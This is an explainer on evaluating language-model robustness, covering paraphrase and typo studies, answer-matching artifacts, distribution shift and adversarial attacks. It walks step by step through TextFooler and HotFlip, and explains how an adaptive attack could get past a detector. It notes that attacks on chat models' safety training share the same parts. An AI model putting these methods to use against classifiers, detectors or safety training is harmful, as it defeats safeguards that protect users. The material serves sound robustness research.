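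Lunardi and colleagues defend their paraphrases by showing that models give more distinct answers as more paraphrases are added, regardless of order. This is weak evidence that the paraphrases preserved meaning, because paraphrases that changed the meaning would also produce more distinct answers.

Another possible reason is memorisation. A model that saw the original questions during training may answer them partly from memory, and a paraphrase would remove that advantage. Lunardi and colleagues found that more models tended to do worse on paraphrases of older benchmarks, which have had longer to leak into training data. But the correlation was only −0.33 across six benchmarks and was not statistically significant.

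The effect of paraphrasing also depends on the prompt. When Romanou and colleagues included worked examples in the prompt, paraphrasing the questions lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score by up to 4.3 points, although it had raised the score without examples. The finding that paraphrases are nearly harmless therefore applies to prompts without worked examples. Romanou and colleagues add that a language model's paraphrase may be easier than the original because it uses more standard language. Paraphrases written by people could be harder.

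In the paraphrase study, models on average gave the same answer to all six versions of about 70% to 85% of the questions. More consistent models tended to be less accurate among those with up to 15 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but more accurate among larger ones. Six of the weakest models had almost identical scores on every benchmark, at about the level of guessing, as if each always chose the same option number.

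### Lighter edits, and edits that help

Brittlebench's typo test misspells half the words in a text, which few people do. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested milder errors in French. It removed apostrophes ("jai" for "j'ai"), removed accents ("ecole" for "école") or replaced letters with their neighbours on a French keyboard. The low-severity setting changed 5% of words and the high-severity setting 10%, with half those rates for apostrophes. Every high-severity text kept all the low-severity errors and added more.

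The benchmark contains 4,200 questions from seven tasks, each in three versions. Yu and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models and three from Google's Gemma 3 family. At high severity, average accuracy fell by between 0.63 and 1.79 points, and only the losses of Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B were statistically significant. Keyboard typos lowered accuracy the most, by between 0.89 and 4.02 points. Even the largest of these losses is smaller than the smallest typo loss in Brittlebench, 4.28 points for Claude Opus 4.5. The studies differ in language and tasks, but the number of errors is an obvious reason for the gap.

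Yu and colleagues also measured whether the models remained well calibrated. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it gives its answers a probability of 70%. When Qwen3 14B gave its answers a probability between 40% and 50%, it was right 51% of the time on the original questions and 34% of the time at high severity, although the average probability it gave was about 46% in both cases.

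The Brier score and negative log-likelihood, two overall measures of the quality of a model's probabilities, worsened for every model as severity rose. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth. Negative log-likelihood is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, so it rises steeply when a model is confidently wrong. Within each family, larger models lost less accuracy at high severity, but their probabilities did not consistently deteriorate less.

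Most of the poor calibration was there before the edits, however. For Gemma 3 27B, high-severity errors raised the negative log-likelihood from 0.873 to 0.897. Yu and colleagues then applied temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's probabilities with a single constant. With the constant fitted on unedited questions, the negative log-likelihood on the edited questions fell to 0.605. Running an ordinary spelling and grammar checker on the text recovered about half of the accuracy that Qwen3 8B had lost at high severity.

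Some edits raise accuracy. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) tested twelve small open models on text with typos, doubled letters or missing letters in 10%, 30% or 50% of the words. Accuracy on MMLU generally fell as the errors increased, and the largest loss from typos was 10.6%, for Phi-3.5-mini. But two versions of Gemma 2 2B scored above their baselines when typos were added to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Other models made small gains on MUSR, which tests reasoning over long stories.

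Small gains like these may be due to chance. When Kodavali and Singh repeated the random edits on MMLU with different seeds, the scores had standard deviations of 0.47 to 1.01 points. MUSR has far fewer questions than MMLU, so its scores should vary more. Also, when a weak model is guessing on a hard test, an edit that changes its guess can raise the score as easily as lower it.

Replacing one wrong option with "None of these" also slightly improved most models' scores on three of the four benchmarks. Kodavali and Singh suggest that models treat the phrase as uninformative and concentrate on the other options. The gain probably has a simpler explanation, which is that the edit removes a wrong answer written to be tempting and so makes the question easier. An edit that preserves the correct answer can therefore still be a poor test of robustness if it changes the question's difficulty.

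### Why harmless edits change answers

A typo can break a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens. For example, a model may represent "probable" as one token but "porbable" as several. Since a typo also changes the letters, comparing a model's responses to the two words cannot separate the effect of the new tokens from that of the misspelling.

Jain, Day and Can (2026) isolated the effect of tokenization in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* by splitting the same text into tokens in different ways. A model's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, normally splits a string in only one way, but its vocabulary allows others. For example, "probable" can also enter the model as "prob" and "able". Any resulting change in the output must come from the split, because the text is the same.

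They then compared the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that it computes at each layer. If h is the hidden state for the normal split and h′ is the one for an alternative split, the displacement is:

x = h′ − h

In OLMo-2 7B, an open model with saved versions from different points in its training, the average displacement shrank during training but did not disappear in any of the plotted layers except the last, where it grew. Typos produced the same pattern. The model had therefore partly learned to treat different ways of splitting the same text as equivalent, without being trained to do so. It solved some programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark only when the prompt was split in an unusual way.

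These experiments show that tokenization alone can change an answer, but not how much of the harm from typos it explains. Brittlebench suggests that it explains only part. Inserting spaces inside words changes the tokens but keeps every letter, and it lowered Qwen3 32B's score by just 0.5 points, compared with 7.5 for typos. The comparison is rough because the program split fewer words than it misspelled. Deleting stopwords leaves the remaining words intact but lowered the same model's score by 5.1 points, so losing information must matter too.

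Zhou and colleagues propose a more general mechanism, which they call perturbation-induced bias. Let M(x) be some internal output of the model for a text x, such as its score for the answer "positive", and let δ be a random edit. The bias is the average change that such edits cause:

bias at x = average over δ of M(x + δ) − M(x)

Zhou and colleagues found that random edits bias many internal features, shifting their scores in one direction on average. Suppose that a model answers "positive" when a score is above zero, and that a favourable review scores 0.5. If random edits lower the score by 0.8 on average, the edited copies will centre on −0.3, and the model will misclassify most of them. If the review had scored 3, the model would still classify the edited copies correctly. Yu and colleagues found this pattern in their French data, where correct answers became wrong mostly when the model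 had given its top two options similar probabilities.

The mechanism could also explain some real gains. If a model already predicts "positive" too often, edits that lower the score for that label will correct some of its errors. Zhou and colleagues found that edits improved performance on some tasks.

A consistent shift in a model's scores is easier to correct than random scatter. Zhou and colleagues estimated the shift from pairs of clean and edited prompts, using a simple linear formula that depends on the input, and subtracted it from the model's scores. This required no correct answers or retraining. The next table gives the average results for three base models, which had not been further trained to follow instructions. The text edits include typos and invisible characters.

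| Model and type of edit | Accuracy lost to edits (%) | Share of the loss recovered (%) | Change on clean prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, format | 26.2 | 20.1 | −4.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B, format | 16.7 | 67.8 | −3.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, format | 17.9 | 93.4 | −2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, text | 21.3 | 66.4 | −16.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B, text | 26.9 | 51.1 | −12.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, text | 2.8 | 55.2 | −1.1 |

The first column is weak evidence of how fragile models are in general, because Zhou and colleagues chose tasks on which edits had already lowered performance by more than 1%. The recovery figures are better evidence for the mechanism, since subtracting an estimated shift could not restore accuracy lost to pure scatter, but they vary widely between tasks. The correction for text edits also considerably lowers performance on clean prompts, so it makes sense only where edited or careless inputs are common.

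### Does strict answer matching inflate the losses?

A scoring program can mark a correct answer wrong because of its format. For example, if quotation marks around a question lead a model to omit Brittlebench's answer tags, the program records an error even if the model named the right option. Part of the measured sensitivity would then come from a failure to follow formatting instructions rather than a worse understanding of the question.

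The largest losses in Brittlebench seem to come partly from answers that the scoring program could not read. With quotation marks added, Llama 3.1 8B fell to about the level of random guessing, and when the prompt also contained worked examples, it scored 10.7%, well below that level. The most likely explanation for such a low score is that many responses contained no letter the program could recognize. If so, the same problem may account for much of the headline loss of 21%.

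A missing or unreadable answer is a real failure for anyone whose software depends on it. On the coding benchmark HumanEval, changes to words reduced Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. Romanou and colleagues attribute this to the model copying the damaged words into its programs, where a split such as "numbe r" stops the code from running. The model may have understood the problem, but its program is still useless. A missing tag would matter much less to a person reading a chat response.

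The second reply is that sensitivity remains under other scoring methods. Yu and colleagues took the valid option to which the model gave the highest probability, so they had no written answers to parse and every response counted as a choice, but accuracy still fell. Zhou and colleagues also read the scores for the possible answers directly. Romanou and colleagues excluded from their chain-of-thought analysis every question for which the program could not extract an answer, and Claude Opus 4.5 still lost 2.4 to 2.8 points.

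Scoring by probability forces a choice between options to which the model may assign almost equal probability, so a tiny shift can change the recorded answer. If the model could reason before answering, it might choose the same option for both wordings.

The evidence therefore supports a real loss of one to a few points from typos and similar errors, but the losses of 20 points or more in weak models are still in doubt. Scoring the same responses twice, once with the strict program and once with a reader who accepts any clear statement of the answer, would help settle this. The difference between the two losses would be the part due to answer matching.

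## How does an adversarial attack differ from random perturbation?

An adversarial attack uses the model's responses to choose its next edit, whereas a perturbation suite chooses its edits without using those responses. The two tests may therefore give very different scores even when they allow the same edits.

Suppose a film review has 200 allowed rewrites, all of them still positive, and a classifier mislabels four of them, or 2%. One rewrite drawn at random exposes the weakness 2% of the time. With k independent draws, the chance of at least one wrong answer is:

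1 − 0.98ᵏ

This comes to 18% for ten draws and 87% for 100. A search of all 200 rewrites finds a wrong answer every time.

Most texts have too many possible rewrites to try them all, so an attack has to find the harmful ones quickly. Random sampling takes 50 tries on average to find one of the four harmful rewrites. An attack that uses the model's responses to identify which words matter might take ten.

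### The parts of an attack

TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a guide to an open-source library of attacks, divides an attack into four parts. A goal function defines success. A transformation generates edits, such as swapping a word for a near synonym, and constraints rule out those that change the text too much. A search method determines which remaining edits to try and in what order. The parts are interchangeable, so a tester can replace the search method and keep the same allowed edits.

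An attacker may aim for any wrong answer or for a specific one. Li and colleagues call the second kind a targeted attack. It is harder because an edit that changes the model's answer from "entailment" to "neutral" fails if the attacker wanted "contradiction". Attacks on a chat model's safety training have the same parts, but their goal is a response that the developers trained the model not to give.

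The search also depends on what the attacker knows. In Li and colleagues' terms, a white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, a grey-box attacker sees the probability the model gives to each answer, and a black-box attacker sees only the final answer. Other papers use "black-box" for anyone without the parameters, including attackers who see the probabilities. An attacker who sees the probabilities can tell whether an edit helped, even if the answer stays the same. If an edit lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.94 to 0.66, the final answer is still "positive", and an attacker who sees only that answer learns almost nothing.

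Each edited text sent to the model is a query, and a real attacker may be able to send only a limited number before the service notices or the cost becomes too high. *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) points out that a tester who owns the model has no such limit and can usually use its parameters too.

In a worked example of scoring from TextAttack's guide, DeepWordBug attacks a small sentiment classifier by misspelling important words. The classifier labels 157 of 200 film reviews correctly, and the attack skips the other 43 because they are already misclassified. It changes the classifier's answer on 128 of the 157 and fails on 29.

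attack success rate = 128 / 157 = 81.5%

accuracy after the attack = 29 / 200 = 14.5%

Accuracy after the attack equals clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack's success rate, but accuracy after the attack and success rate can rank models differently. A model with 90% clean accuracy and a 60% success rate against it has 36% accuracy after the attack, while a model with 60% clean accuracy and a 50% success rate has only 30%. Li and colleagues define the success rate differently, as the share of the whole test set that the model gets wrong after the attack, which would be 64% for the first model. Success rates from different papers are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

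### TextFooler, step by step

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which replaces words with near synonyms until the model's answer changes. It needs the model's probabilities but not its parameters. In this example, which follows the published algorithm but uses invented scores, TextFooler attacks a classifier that gives the review "A warm and funny film that deserves a wide audience" a score of 0.94 for "positive".

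TextFooler first ranks the words by importance. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the score for the correct label falls:

importance of a word = score for the full text − score without the word

If deleting a word changes the predicted label, the algorithm adds the rise in the new label's score to that word's importance score. It also drops common words such as "and" and "that" from the ranking, because replacing them would usually make the sentence ungrammatical.

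| Deleted word | Score for "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| funny | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| warm | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| deserves | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| audience | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| wide | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| film | 0.94 | 0.00 |

The attack starts with "funny" and collects up to 50 substitutes whose word vectors have a similarity above 0.7 to the vector for "funny". Word vectors are lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings have similar vectors. The attack discards any substitute that is a different part of speech, then puts each remaining one into the sentence and uses a separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, to check that the new sentence is similar enough to the old one.

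Suppose "amusing", "humorous" and "comical" pass these filters, and the classifier's scores for the three versions are 0.91, 0.89 and 0.66. All are above 0.5, so the label stays the same. TextFooler keeps "comical", which lowers the score most, and moves on to "warm". The candidates are "hot" (0.60), "tepid" (0.38) and "lukewarm" (0.31). Both "tepid" and "lukewarm" flip the label, so TextFooler chooses the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original. If that is "tepid", the attack ends with "A tepid and comical film that deserves a wide audience", which the classifier labels negative.

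This took 17 queries: one for the original, ten for the deletions and six for the candidates. If each of the six content words had 50 substitutes, there would be more than 17 billion versions of the sentence, and TextFooler would examine at most 311 of them. It examines so few because it is greedy, meaning that it fixes each choice before considering the next word. It can therefore miss two swaps that flip the label only when combined.

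"Tepid" is a poor synonym for "warm" when describing a film, and the procedure is not guaranteed to prevent such a choice. The similarity check in the printed algorithm also compares each new version with the previous one, although Jin and colleagues describe a comparison with the original text. Several small changes, each acceptable alone, can then add up to a large one.

Jin and colleagues ran the attack on up to 1,000 texts from each of several datasets. The next table gives the results for BERT, a Google language model that they fine-tuned for each task.

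| Dataset | Average length (words) | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Words changed (%) | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (short film reviews) | 20 | 86.0 | 11.5 | 16.7 | 166 |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 215 | 90.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 | 1,134 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 152 | 97.0 | 6.6 | 13.9 | 827 |
| AG News (topics) | 43 | 94.2 | 12.5 | 22.0 | 357 |
| Fake News | 885 | 97.8 | 19.3 | 11.7 | 4,403 |

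On the short reviews, changing about three words was enough on average. On IMDB, Jin and colleagues reduced the accuracy of an older type of network from 89.2% to zero. The AG News result needs more caution because the attack replaced more than a fifth of the words in each story, and the average similarity between the original and edited texts was 0.57, the lowest of the five datasets.

### HotFlip and the use of gradients

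An attacker with the model's parameters can find out which words matter without deleting them one by one. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) showed how to estimate the effect of every possible single-character change at once. Its target was a news classifier that reads text character by character.

The classifier receives each character as a list with one entry per symbol in the alphabet. The entry for the actual character is 1 and all the others are 0. The loss J measures how wrong the model is about the correct answer, and its gradient gives, for each entry, the rate at which J would change if that entry rose slightly. Replacing character a with character b lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1, so:

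estimated rise in loss = ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

If the gradient of the loss is 0.7 for "P" and −0.2 for "d" at some position, changing "d" to "P" there should raise the loss by about 0.9. HotFlip computes this difference for every position and symbol and picks the largest. A text of 100 characters with an alphabet of 70 symbols has 6,900 possible changes. Testing each one would take 6,900 runs of the model, whereas HotFlip needs one forward pass to get the loss and one backward pass to get the gradient.

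The result is an estimate because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and replacing a whole character is a large change. HotFlip therefore recomputes the gradient after each edit when it makes several. It uses a beam search, which keeps the ten most promising versions of the text at every step instead of only the best one.

In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" made the classifier switch its label for a story about Soweto's anniversary from "World" (57% confidence) to "Sci/Tech" (95% confidence). When it could change up to 10% of the characters, the attack made the classifier choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence on more than nine in ten stories. An attacker that queried the model with random character changes was much less effective. Crowd workers were hardly affected, with a median accuracy of 87.5% on clean stories and 85.7% on edited ones.

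Ebrahimi and colleagues adapted HotFlip to swap whole words, with strict constraints on similarity and part of speech. With one or two swaps, it fooled the classifier on only 41 film reviews, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly. TextFooler's success rate on BERT for short film reviews works out at 87%. The models and datasets differ, but TextFooler also has looser rules. It accepts less similar substitutes and may replace as many words as necessary. An attack's success rate therefore reflects how much freedom the attacker had as well as how fragile the model is.

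### How much the search adds

To isolate the effect of search, a tester should hold everything else constant. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) does this for the choice of replacement token. The study picked random positions in each of 300 Wikipedia passages. At each position, a version of HotFlip used the gradient to shortlist 50 tokens, tried each one and kept the one that raised the model's loss most, or left the original token if none raised it. For each edit the attack made, a control put a random vocabulary token in the same position.

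Chan and colleagues tested small models, four sizes of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5. They gave the models no questions to answer and measured the average negative log-likelihood of text, which is higher when the model predicts the text less well. For the smallest GPT-2, it was 3.92 on clean text. With edits at up to 5% of positions, it rose to 4.81 for random tokens and 5.38 for tokens chosen by HotFlip. At 30%, the figures were 8.52 and 11.03. HotFlip raised it more on average than random tokens did in all six models at both rates. HotFlip also changed the text the models then generated more than random tokens did, although that gap was smaller. At 30%, the smallest GPT-2 scored 0.64 for HotFlip and 0.57 for random tokens, on a scale where 0 means identical output.

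Most of the attack's advantage seems to come from trying many candidates, not from the gradient alone. When the shortlist held only the token ranked first by the gradient, the loss at 30% was 8.91, barely above the 8.52 for random tokens. With 100 candidates, it was 11.65. The comparison with random tokens is rough, because an attack with only one candidate may find fewer useful edits. In preliminary tests, Chen and colleagues also saw no benefit from using gradients instead of the model's probabilities to choose which words to edit.

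The loss figures probably overstate the harm. The formula in *How Perturbations Propagate* computes loss over every token in the edited passage, apparently including the inserted ones, so an attack can raise the loss just by inserting unlikely tokens. The replacements also did not have to preserve meaning. The experiment shows that an edit found by search is worse than a random one in the same place, but it can't show how many correct answers a search would make wrong.

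Chen and colleagues' results address that question more directly. They added typos to 1,000 short film reviews and tested RoBERTa-base, a successor to BERT, on at least 100 edited copies of each review at every level of severity. The model's accuracy without added typos was 95.3%. One set of copies had typos in random places, and the other had them in words that the researchers identified as important from the model's probabilities. For each set, they calculated the average accuracy and the share of reviews that the model got right in every copy.

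| Severity | Random places, average (%) | Random places, all copies right (%) | Important words, average (%) | Important words, all copies right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90.1 | 35.5 | 71.7 | 66.3 |
| 0.1 | 84.5 | 13.5 | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| 0.2 | 73.5 | 2.1 | 54.6 | 29.7 |

At the lightest setting, the same random typos give a score of 90.1% if the tester averages over the 100 copies of each review, and 35.5% if the tester takes the worst copy. The drop would have been even larger if all reviews were equally fragile, because with a 9.9% failure rate on every review, almost none would get through 100 tries without a failure. More than a third did, so the failures must be concentrated in the others.

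Typos in important words do far more harm on average than random typos, lowering accuracy to 71.7%, but they change the model's classification of fewer reviews in total. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because the guided attack targets only a few words. If the model can cope with typos in those words, the attack never reaches the seemingly unimportant word where a typo would have worked.

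### What a failed attack proves

A tester who ran only the guided attack at the lightest setting would have reported RoBERTa's accuracy under attack as 66.3%. The random copies prove that its true adversarial accuracy is at most 35.5%, provided that all of them are fair edits, and a better search might lower that bound further. Accuracy under any attack is only an upper bound on true adversarial accuracy. One successful edit proves that an item is vulnerable, but an attack can fail on a vulnerable item because the budget ran out or the search missed the edits that work.

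Running several attacks tightens the bound if the tester counts an item as robust only when it survives every attack. Suppose 40% of items survive one attack and 35% survive another. The combined figure is 35% if every item that survives the second attack also survives the first, and zero if no item survives both. Reporting the lower of the two averages would give 35% in either case.

Certification tries to prove that no combination of allowed substitutes can fool the model. The method that Jia and colleagues used in 2019 encloses the vectors for each word and its substitutes in a box, then calculates the range of outputs that points in the boxes could produce, taking all the words together. If even the worst output in that range gives the correct label, the method certifies the item. The boxes also contain points that don't belong to any word, so the range is often wider than it needs to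 be, and some safe items are not certified.

certified accuracy ≤ true adversarial accuracy ≤ accuracy after an attack

If a model has certificates for 45 of 100 items and an attack breaks 40, its true adversarial accuracy is between 45% and 60%. The other 15 items are undecided because the attack found no harmful edit and the certification could not rule one out. A certificate covers only the edits in its definition, so a model that provably withstands every listed synonym may still fail on a typo.

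### Do successful attacks keep the correct answer?

The upper bound holds only if every edit counted as a success preserves the correct label. If an edit makes a review call a film "tepid" and the classifier labels the review negative, the classifier may well be right. Counting this as an error can push the measured accuracy below the true adversarial accuracy, and the figure is then neither an upper nor a lower bound.

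Searching makes this problem worse than it is in a perturbation suite. Among the many substitutes for a word, some will change the meaning and still pass the filters. Those are among the most likely to change a good model's answer, so an attack that searches for changed answers will tend to select them. One attack that Chen and colleagues examined turned "I love the way that it took chances" into "I hate the way that it took chances", and the changed prediction was counted as a success. Their annotators judged only 20.0% of the texts from a synonym attack to be valid, 25.5% from one that used a language model to suggest words, and 31.5% from a typo attack. Validity mostly fell with heavier editing. Filters based on grammar, sentence similarity or the probability a language model assigned to the text did not reliably separate valid texts from invalid ones, which casts doubt on safeguards like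 TextFooler's.

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, built this objection into the score. They ran five attacks, including TextFooler and DeepWordBug, on 19 fine-tuned models. The tasks were MNLI, a standard dataset for natural language inference, and AG News. The usual success rate requires only a wrong prediction on an item that the model originally got right. Gupta and colleagues multiply three conditions for each such item, with x′ as the edited text:

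success on x = [f(x′) ≠ y] × [the detector accepts x′] × [the true label of x′ is still y]

The detector is a BERT classifier that Gupta and colleagues trained to distinguish original texts from TextFooler's edited versions of them. They then used it against all five attacks. A detector that rejected every text would reduce the success rate to zero, so they also report its false alarms. It rejected 6.6% of genuine MNLI items and 0.8% of genuine news stories.

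Under the stricter formula, TextFooler's success rate on MNLI against GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, fell from 94.9% to 6%. DeepWordBug's rate fell the least of the five on MNLI, but it still dropped by 51.5 points there and by 20.3 on AG News. On MNLI, where a single word can determine whether one sentence entails another, three of the five attacks changed the true label of about 40% of the items on average. BAE, which uses a language model to choose replacement words, changed more, and DeepWordBug changed fewer, as expected of an attack that edits only characters. On AG News, where a single word seldom determines a story's topic, the rate ranged from 11% to 32%.

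These results don't show that GPT-2 XL withstands 94% of TextFooler's attacks. TextFooler is one of the three attacks with a label-changing rate of about 40%. If that rate also holds for GPT-2 XL, removing the edits that changed the label would leave a success rate of at least 55%. Most of the remaining fall to 6% must come from the detector, which was trained on TextFooler's edits. The label condition reflects the attack's quality, whereas the detection condition reflects an additional defence that most deployed models may not have. Gupta and colleagues also report the two effects separately, and those figures are easier to interpret than the combined one.

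The label figures are also uncertain. Gupta and colleagues used 100 examples from each dataset, so a rate of 40% for one model has a standard error of about 5 points. Testing 19 models reduces this error less than 19 independent samples would, because all the models received edited versions of the same examples. GPT-4 judged the true labels, with an estimated error rate of 10–20%. If its mistakes are equally frequent in both directions, a measured rate of 40% corresponds to a true rate of about 38% with 10% error and 33% with 20%.

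Other evidence suggests that the edits were worse than GPT-4's labels indicate. When one author checked a sample by hand, 35% of TextFooler's edited MNLI items were unusable because they made no sense or fell between two labels. GPT-4 had to label such items anyway. Even allowing for these uncertainties, a large minority of TextFooler's apparent successes on MNLI are unfair tests of the model.

The detection results are weaker evidence, because none of the attacks was adaptive. An adaptive attack takes the defence into account, here by searching for an edit that fools the classifier and also passes the detector. The five attacks took no account of the detector and stopped at the first edit that changed the model's answer. By the rough calculation above, the detector caught about 89% of TextFooler's valid edits. If an item had 20 such edits and the detector had an independent 89% chance of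 catching each one, it would catch all 20 with probability 0.89²⁰, or about 10%. An attack that kept searching would succeed on the other 90% or so of such items. Edits of the same sentence resemble each other, so the chances aren't independent, but the example shows why an attack that keeps searching can succeed even when the detector catches most edits.

The detector caught between 40% and 84% of edits from most of the attacks it had not been trained on, with BAE as the exception, so it had learned more than patterns specific to TextFooler. However, those attacks were not designed to evade the detector.

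Ebrahimi and colleagues had already found that a defence can look better against a weak attack than a strong one. They trained a classifier on texts edited by a quick version of HotFlip that made all its changes in one step. HotFlip's full beam search still succeeded on 69% of items, down from 98% before the training. Training on random character changes instead reduced the success rate only to 96%. A reliable test of a defence therefore needs an attack that is designed against that defence and searches at least as thoroughly as the attack used to build it.

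### Adversarial datasets

Running a new attack on every model takes a lot of computation, and someone has to check the edits each time. Researchers have therefore also published fixed sets of adversarial items, which people wrote or checked once and anyone can reuse.

Robin Jia and Percy Liang created Adversarial SQuAD in 2017 to test question answering. It takes passages and questions from SQuAD, a dataset based on Wikipedia, and adds to each passage a sentence that shares many words with the question but does not answer it. If the question is "When did the harbour bridge open?", the added sentence might be "The harbour tunnel opened in 1961." The correct answer stays the same, but a model that picks the sentence sharing the most words with the question will answer 1961. A program drafted the sentences and people corrected them. One version of the dataset adds one of these sentences at random.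 Another tries several and keeps the one that misleads the model most, which makes it a search rather than a random perturbation.

For ANLI (Adversarial Natural Language Inference, 2019), people searched for the adversarial examples. Writers received a passage and a target label, and tried to write a hypothesis that a model would misclassify. They saw the model's prediction after each attempt and could try again. Other people then checked the labels. The process ran for three rounds, each against a stronger model. Because each hypothesis is new text rather than an edit of an existing one, ANLI can measure a model's accuracy but not how much an edit lowers it. Writers can use reasoning and world knowledge that synonym lists lack, so they may expose weaknesses that word-swapping attacks cannot.

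AdvGLUE (2021) collects examples produced by automatic attacks on GLUE, a group of language-understanding tasks that includes sentiment classification and natural language inference. It filters them with automatic checks and then with human reviewers. This deals with much of the validity problem, because people have to review a fixed set only once.

A fixed set has a different drawback, because its items were found by searching against older models, not the new one. In the earlier example of a review with 200 rewrites, an old model might fail on numbers 17, 48, 90 and 151. The attack stops at the first failure, so number 17 goes into the dataset. A new model that fails on 20, 61, 105 and 188 instead would answer number 17 correctly. On a dataset full of such reviews, the old model would score zero and the new one 100%, although a search would find a failure in both models for every review.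 The apparent gain of 100 points would come entirely from how the dataset was made.

Models tend to share weaknesses, so the gain is usually smaller. Li and colleagues report that adversarial examples often transfer between models with different designs, and even between datasets. Some old sets also remain difficult. The best fine-tuned model that Gupta and colleagues tested on ANLI's third round scored just under 50%, more than 40 points below its accuracy on ordinary items. A low score on a fixed set is still informative if the labels are right. A high score is harder to interpret, because the new model may be more robust, have different weak points, or have seen the published items during training.

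One advantage of fixed sets over live attacks for comparing models is that every model answers the same questions. A fair comparison should still leave out the models that the attackers used to build the set, because those models' low scores partly result from how the texts were selected. Any other model's score is its accuracy on a particular collection of unusual texts, which can be compared with its accuracy on ordinary ones.

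## How is a model tested on data from a different population?

To measure robustness to distribution shift, a tester scores a model on two datasets for the same task, one from the population that supplied its training data and one from a different population. For example, a tester might use tweets as the second dataset for a sentiment classifier trained on product reviews. The tweets are real texts with their own labels, so there are no edits that could have changed the correct answer. But a drop in accuracy is harder to interpret than in a perturbation test, because the two datasets share no items. If accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, the tweets may be unfamiliar to the model, they may be harder for any model, or the people who labelled them may have followed different rules from those used for the reviews.

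### Changes in the texts and changes in the answers

The probability of drawing a text x with the correct answer y has two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) defines the main types of shift using probabilities such as P(x), which is how common a text x is, and P(y | x), which is the probability that y is its correct answer. In a covariate shift, only P(x) changes. The new texts may differ in topic or style, or come from another year, region or group of users, but each text keeps the same correct answer. In a concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same text has a different correct answer. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a negative word that becomes slang for something good.

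Differences in time, region or users can cause either type of shift. A new year brings reviews of new products (covariate shift) and new meanings for old words (concept shift). A good model can in principle cope with any covariate shift, but *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that no model can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels. If a company decides that three-star reviews now count as negative rather than neutral, a classifier that still applies the old rule will lose accuracy even though it reads reviews as well as before.

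*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) describes a partial remedy for concept shift: adding an indicator of the domain or task to the input. The model can then give different answers to the same review under different labelling rules, and the concept shift becomes a covariate shift. The paper uses "label shift" to mean concept shift, but other papers use it to mean a change in how common each answer is, with P(x | y) fixed. Label shift in this second sense can lower accuracy even if the model handles each kind of text as well as before. For example, a classifier that gets 95% of positive reviews and 70% of negative ones right has an accuracy of 90% when 80% of the reviews are positive, but 75% when only 20% are.

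Challenge sets are written to expose one known weakness, such as judging two sentences equivalent because they share most of their words. Their mix of examples is therefore unlike anyone's ordinary writing. Gupta and colleagues, whose work on attacks the previous section described, also tested models on shifted datasets and challenge sets. Accuracy fell below 44% only on challenge sets. They recommend that researchers state which type of shift they are testing, since failure on a challenge set doesn't necessarily mean failure on, for example, a new genre.

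### How benchmarks choose their datasets

Koh and colleagues introduced WILDS in 2020 as a benchmark of shifts that occur in real use. According to *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, the main finding from WILDS was that models consistently had substantially lower accuracy outside their training domain. GLUE-X (2023) provides shifted test sets for the tasks in GLUE. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) objected that earlier benchmarks, including GLUE-X, relied largely on popular datasets, some of which hardly differed from the training data. They proposed a procedure for selecting datasets and used it to build BOSS, which covers five tasks, each with one dataset for training and three for testing under shift.

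The training dataset has to be large and varied. For sentiment classification, Yuan and colleagues chose Amazon reviews of 29 types of product. They averaged the vectors of the texts in each candidate dataset and measured how similar the averages were. They also fine-tuned T5-large, a Google language model, on the Amazon reviews and tested it on every candidate. The table gives the results.

| Dataset | Source | Similarity to Amazon (maximum 100) | Accuracy (%) |
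|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Product reviews | 100 | 90.9 |
| DSC | Product reviews | 86.0 | 95.6 |
| DynaSent | Sentences chosen or written to be difficult | 57.3 | 47.4 |
| Yelp | Business reviews | 49.2 | 89.3 |
| IMDb | Film reviews | 36.7 | 92.7 |
| SST | Sentences from film reviews | 33.7 | 75.2 |
| SemEval | Tweets | 24.7 | 49.9 |

Yuan and colleagues allowed at most one dataset per source. Among datasets that were not too similar to the training data, they preferred those that lowered accuracy most. They selected DynaSent, SemEval and SST.

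Similarity does not reliably predict accuracy here. The model did better on IMDb than on Amazon's own test set, although IMDb is less similar to Amazon than DynaSent is. This may be partly because IMDb and DSC contain no neutral reviews, which makes them easier. SST contains neutral items, and its texts average 19 words, compared with more than 200 in IMDb. The change from products to films therefore can't account for the whole drop in accuracy from 90.9% to 75.2%.

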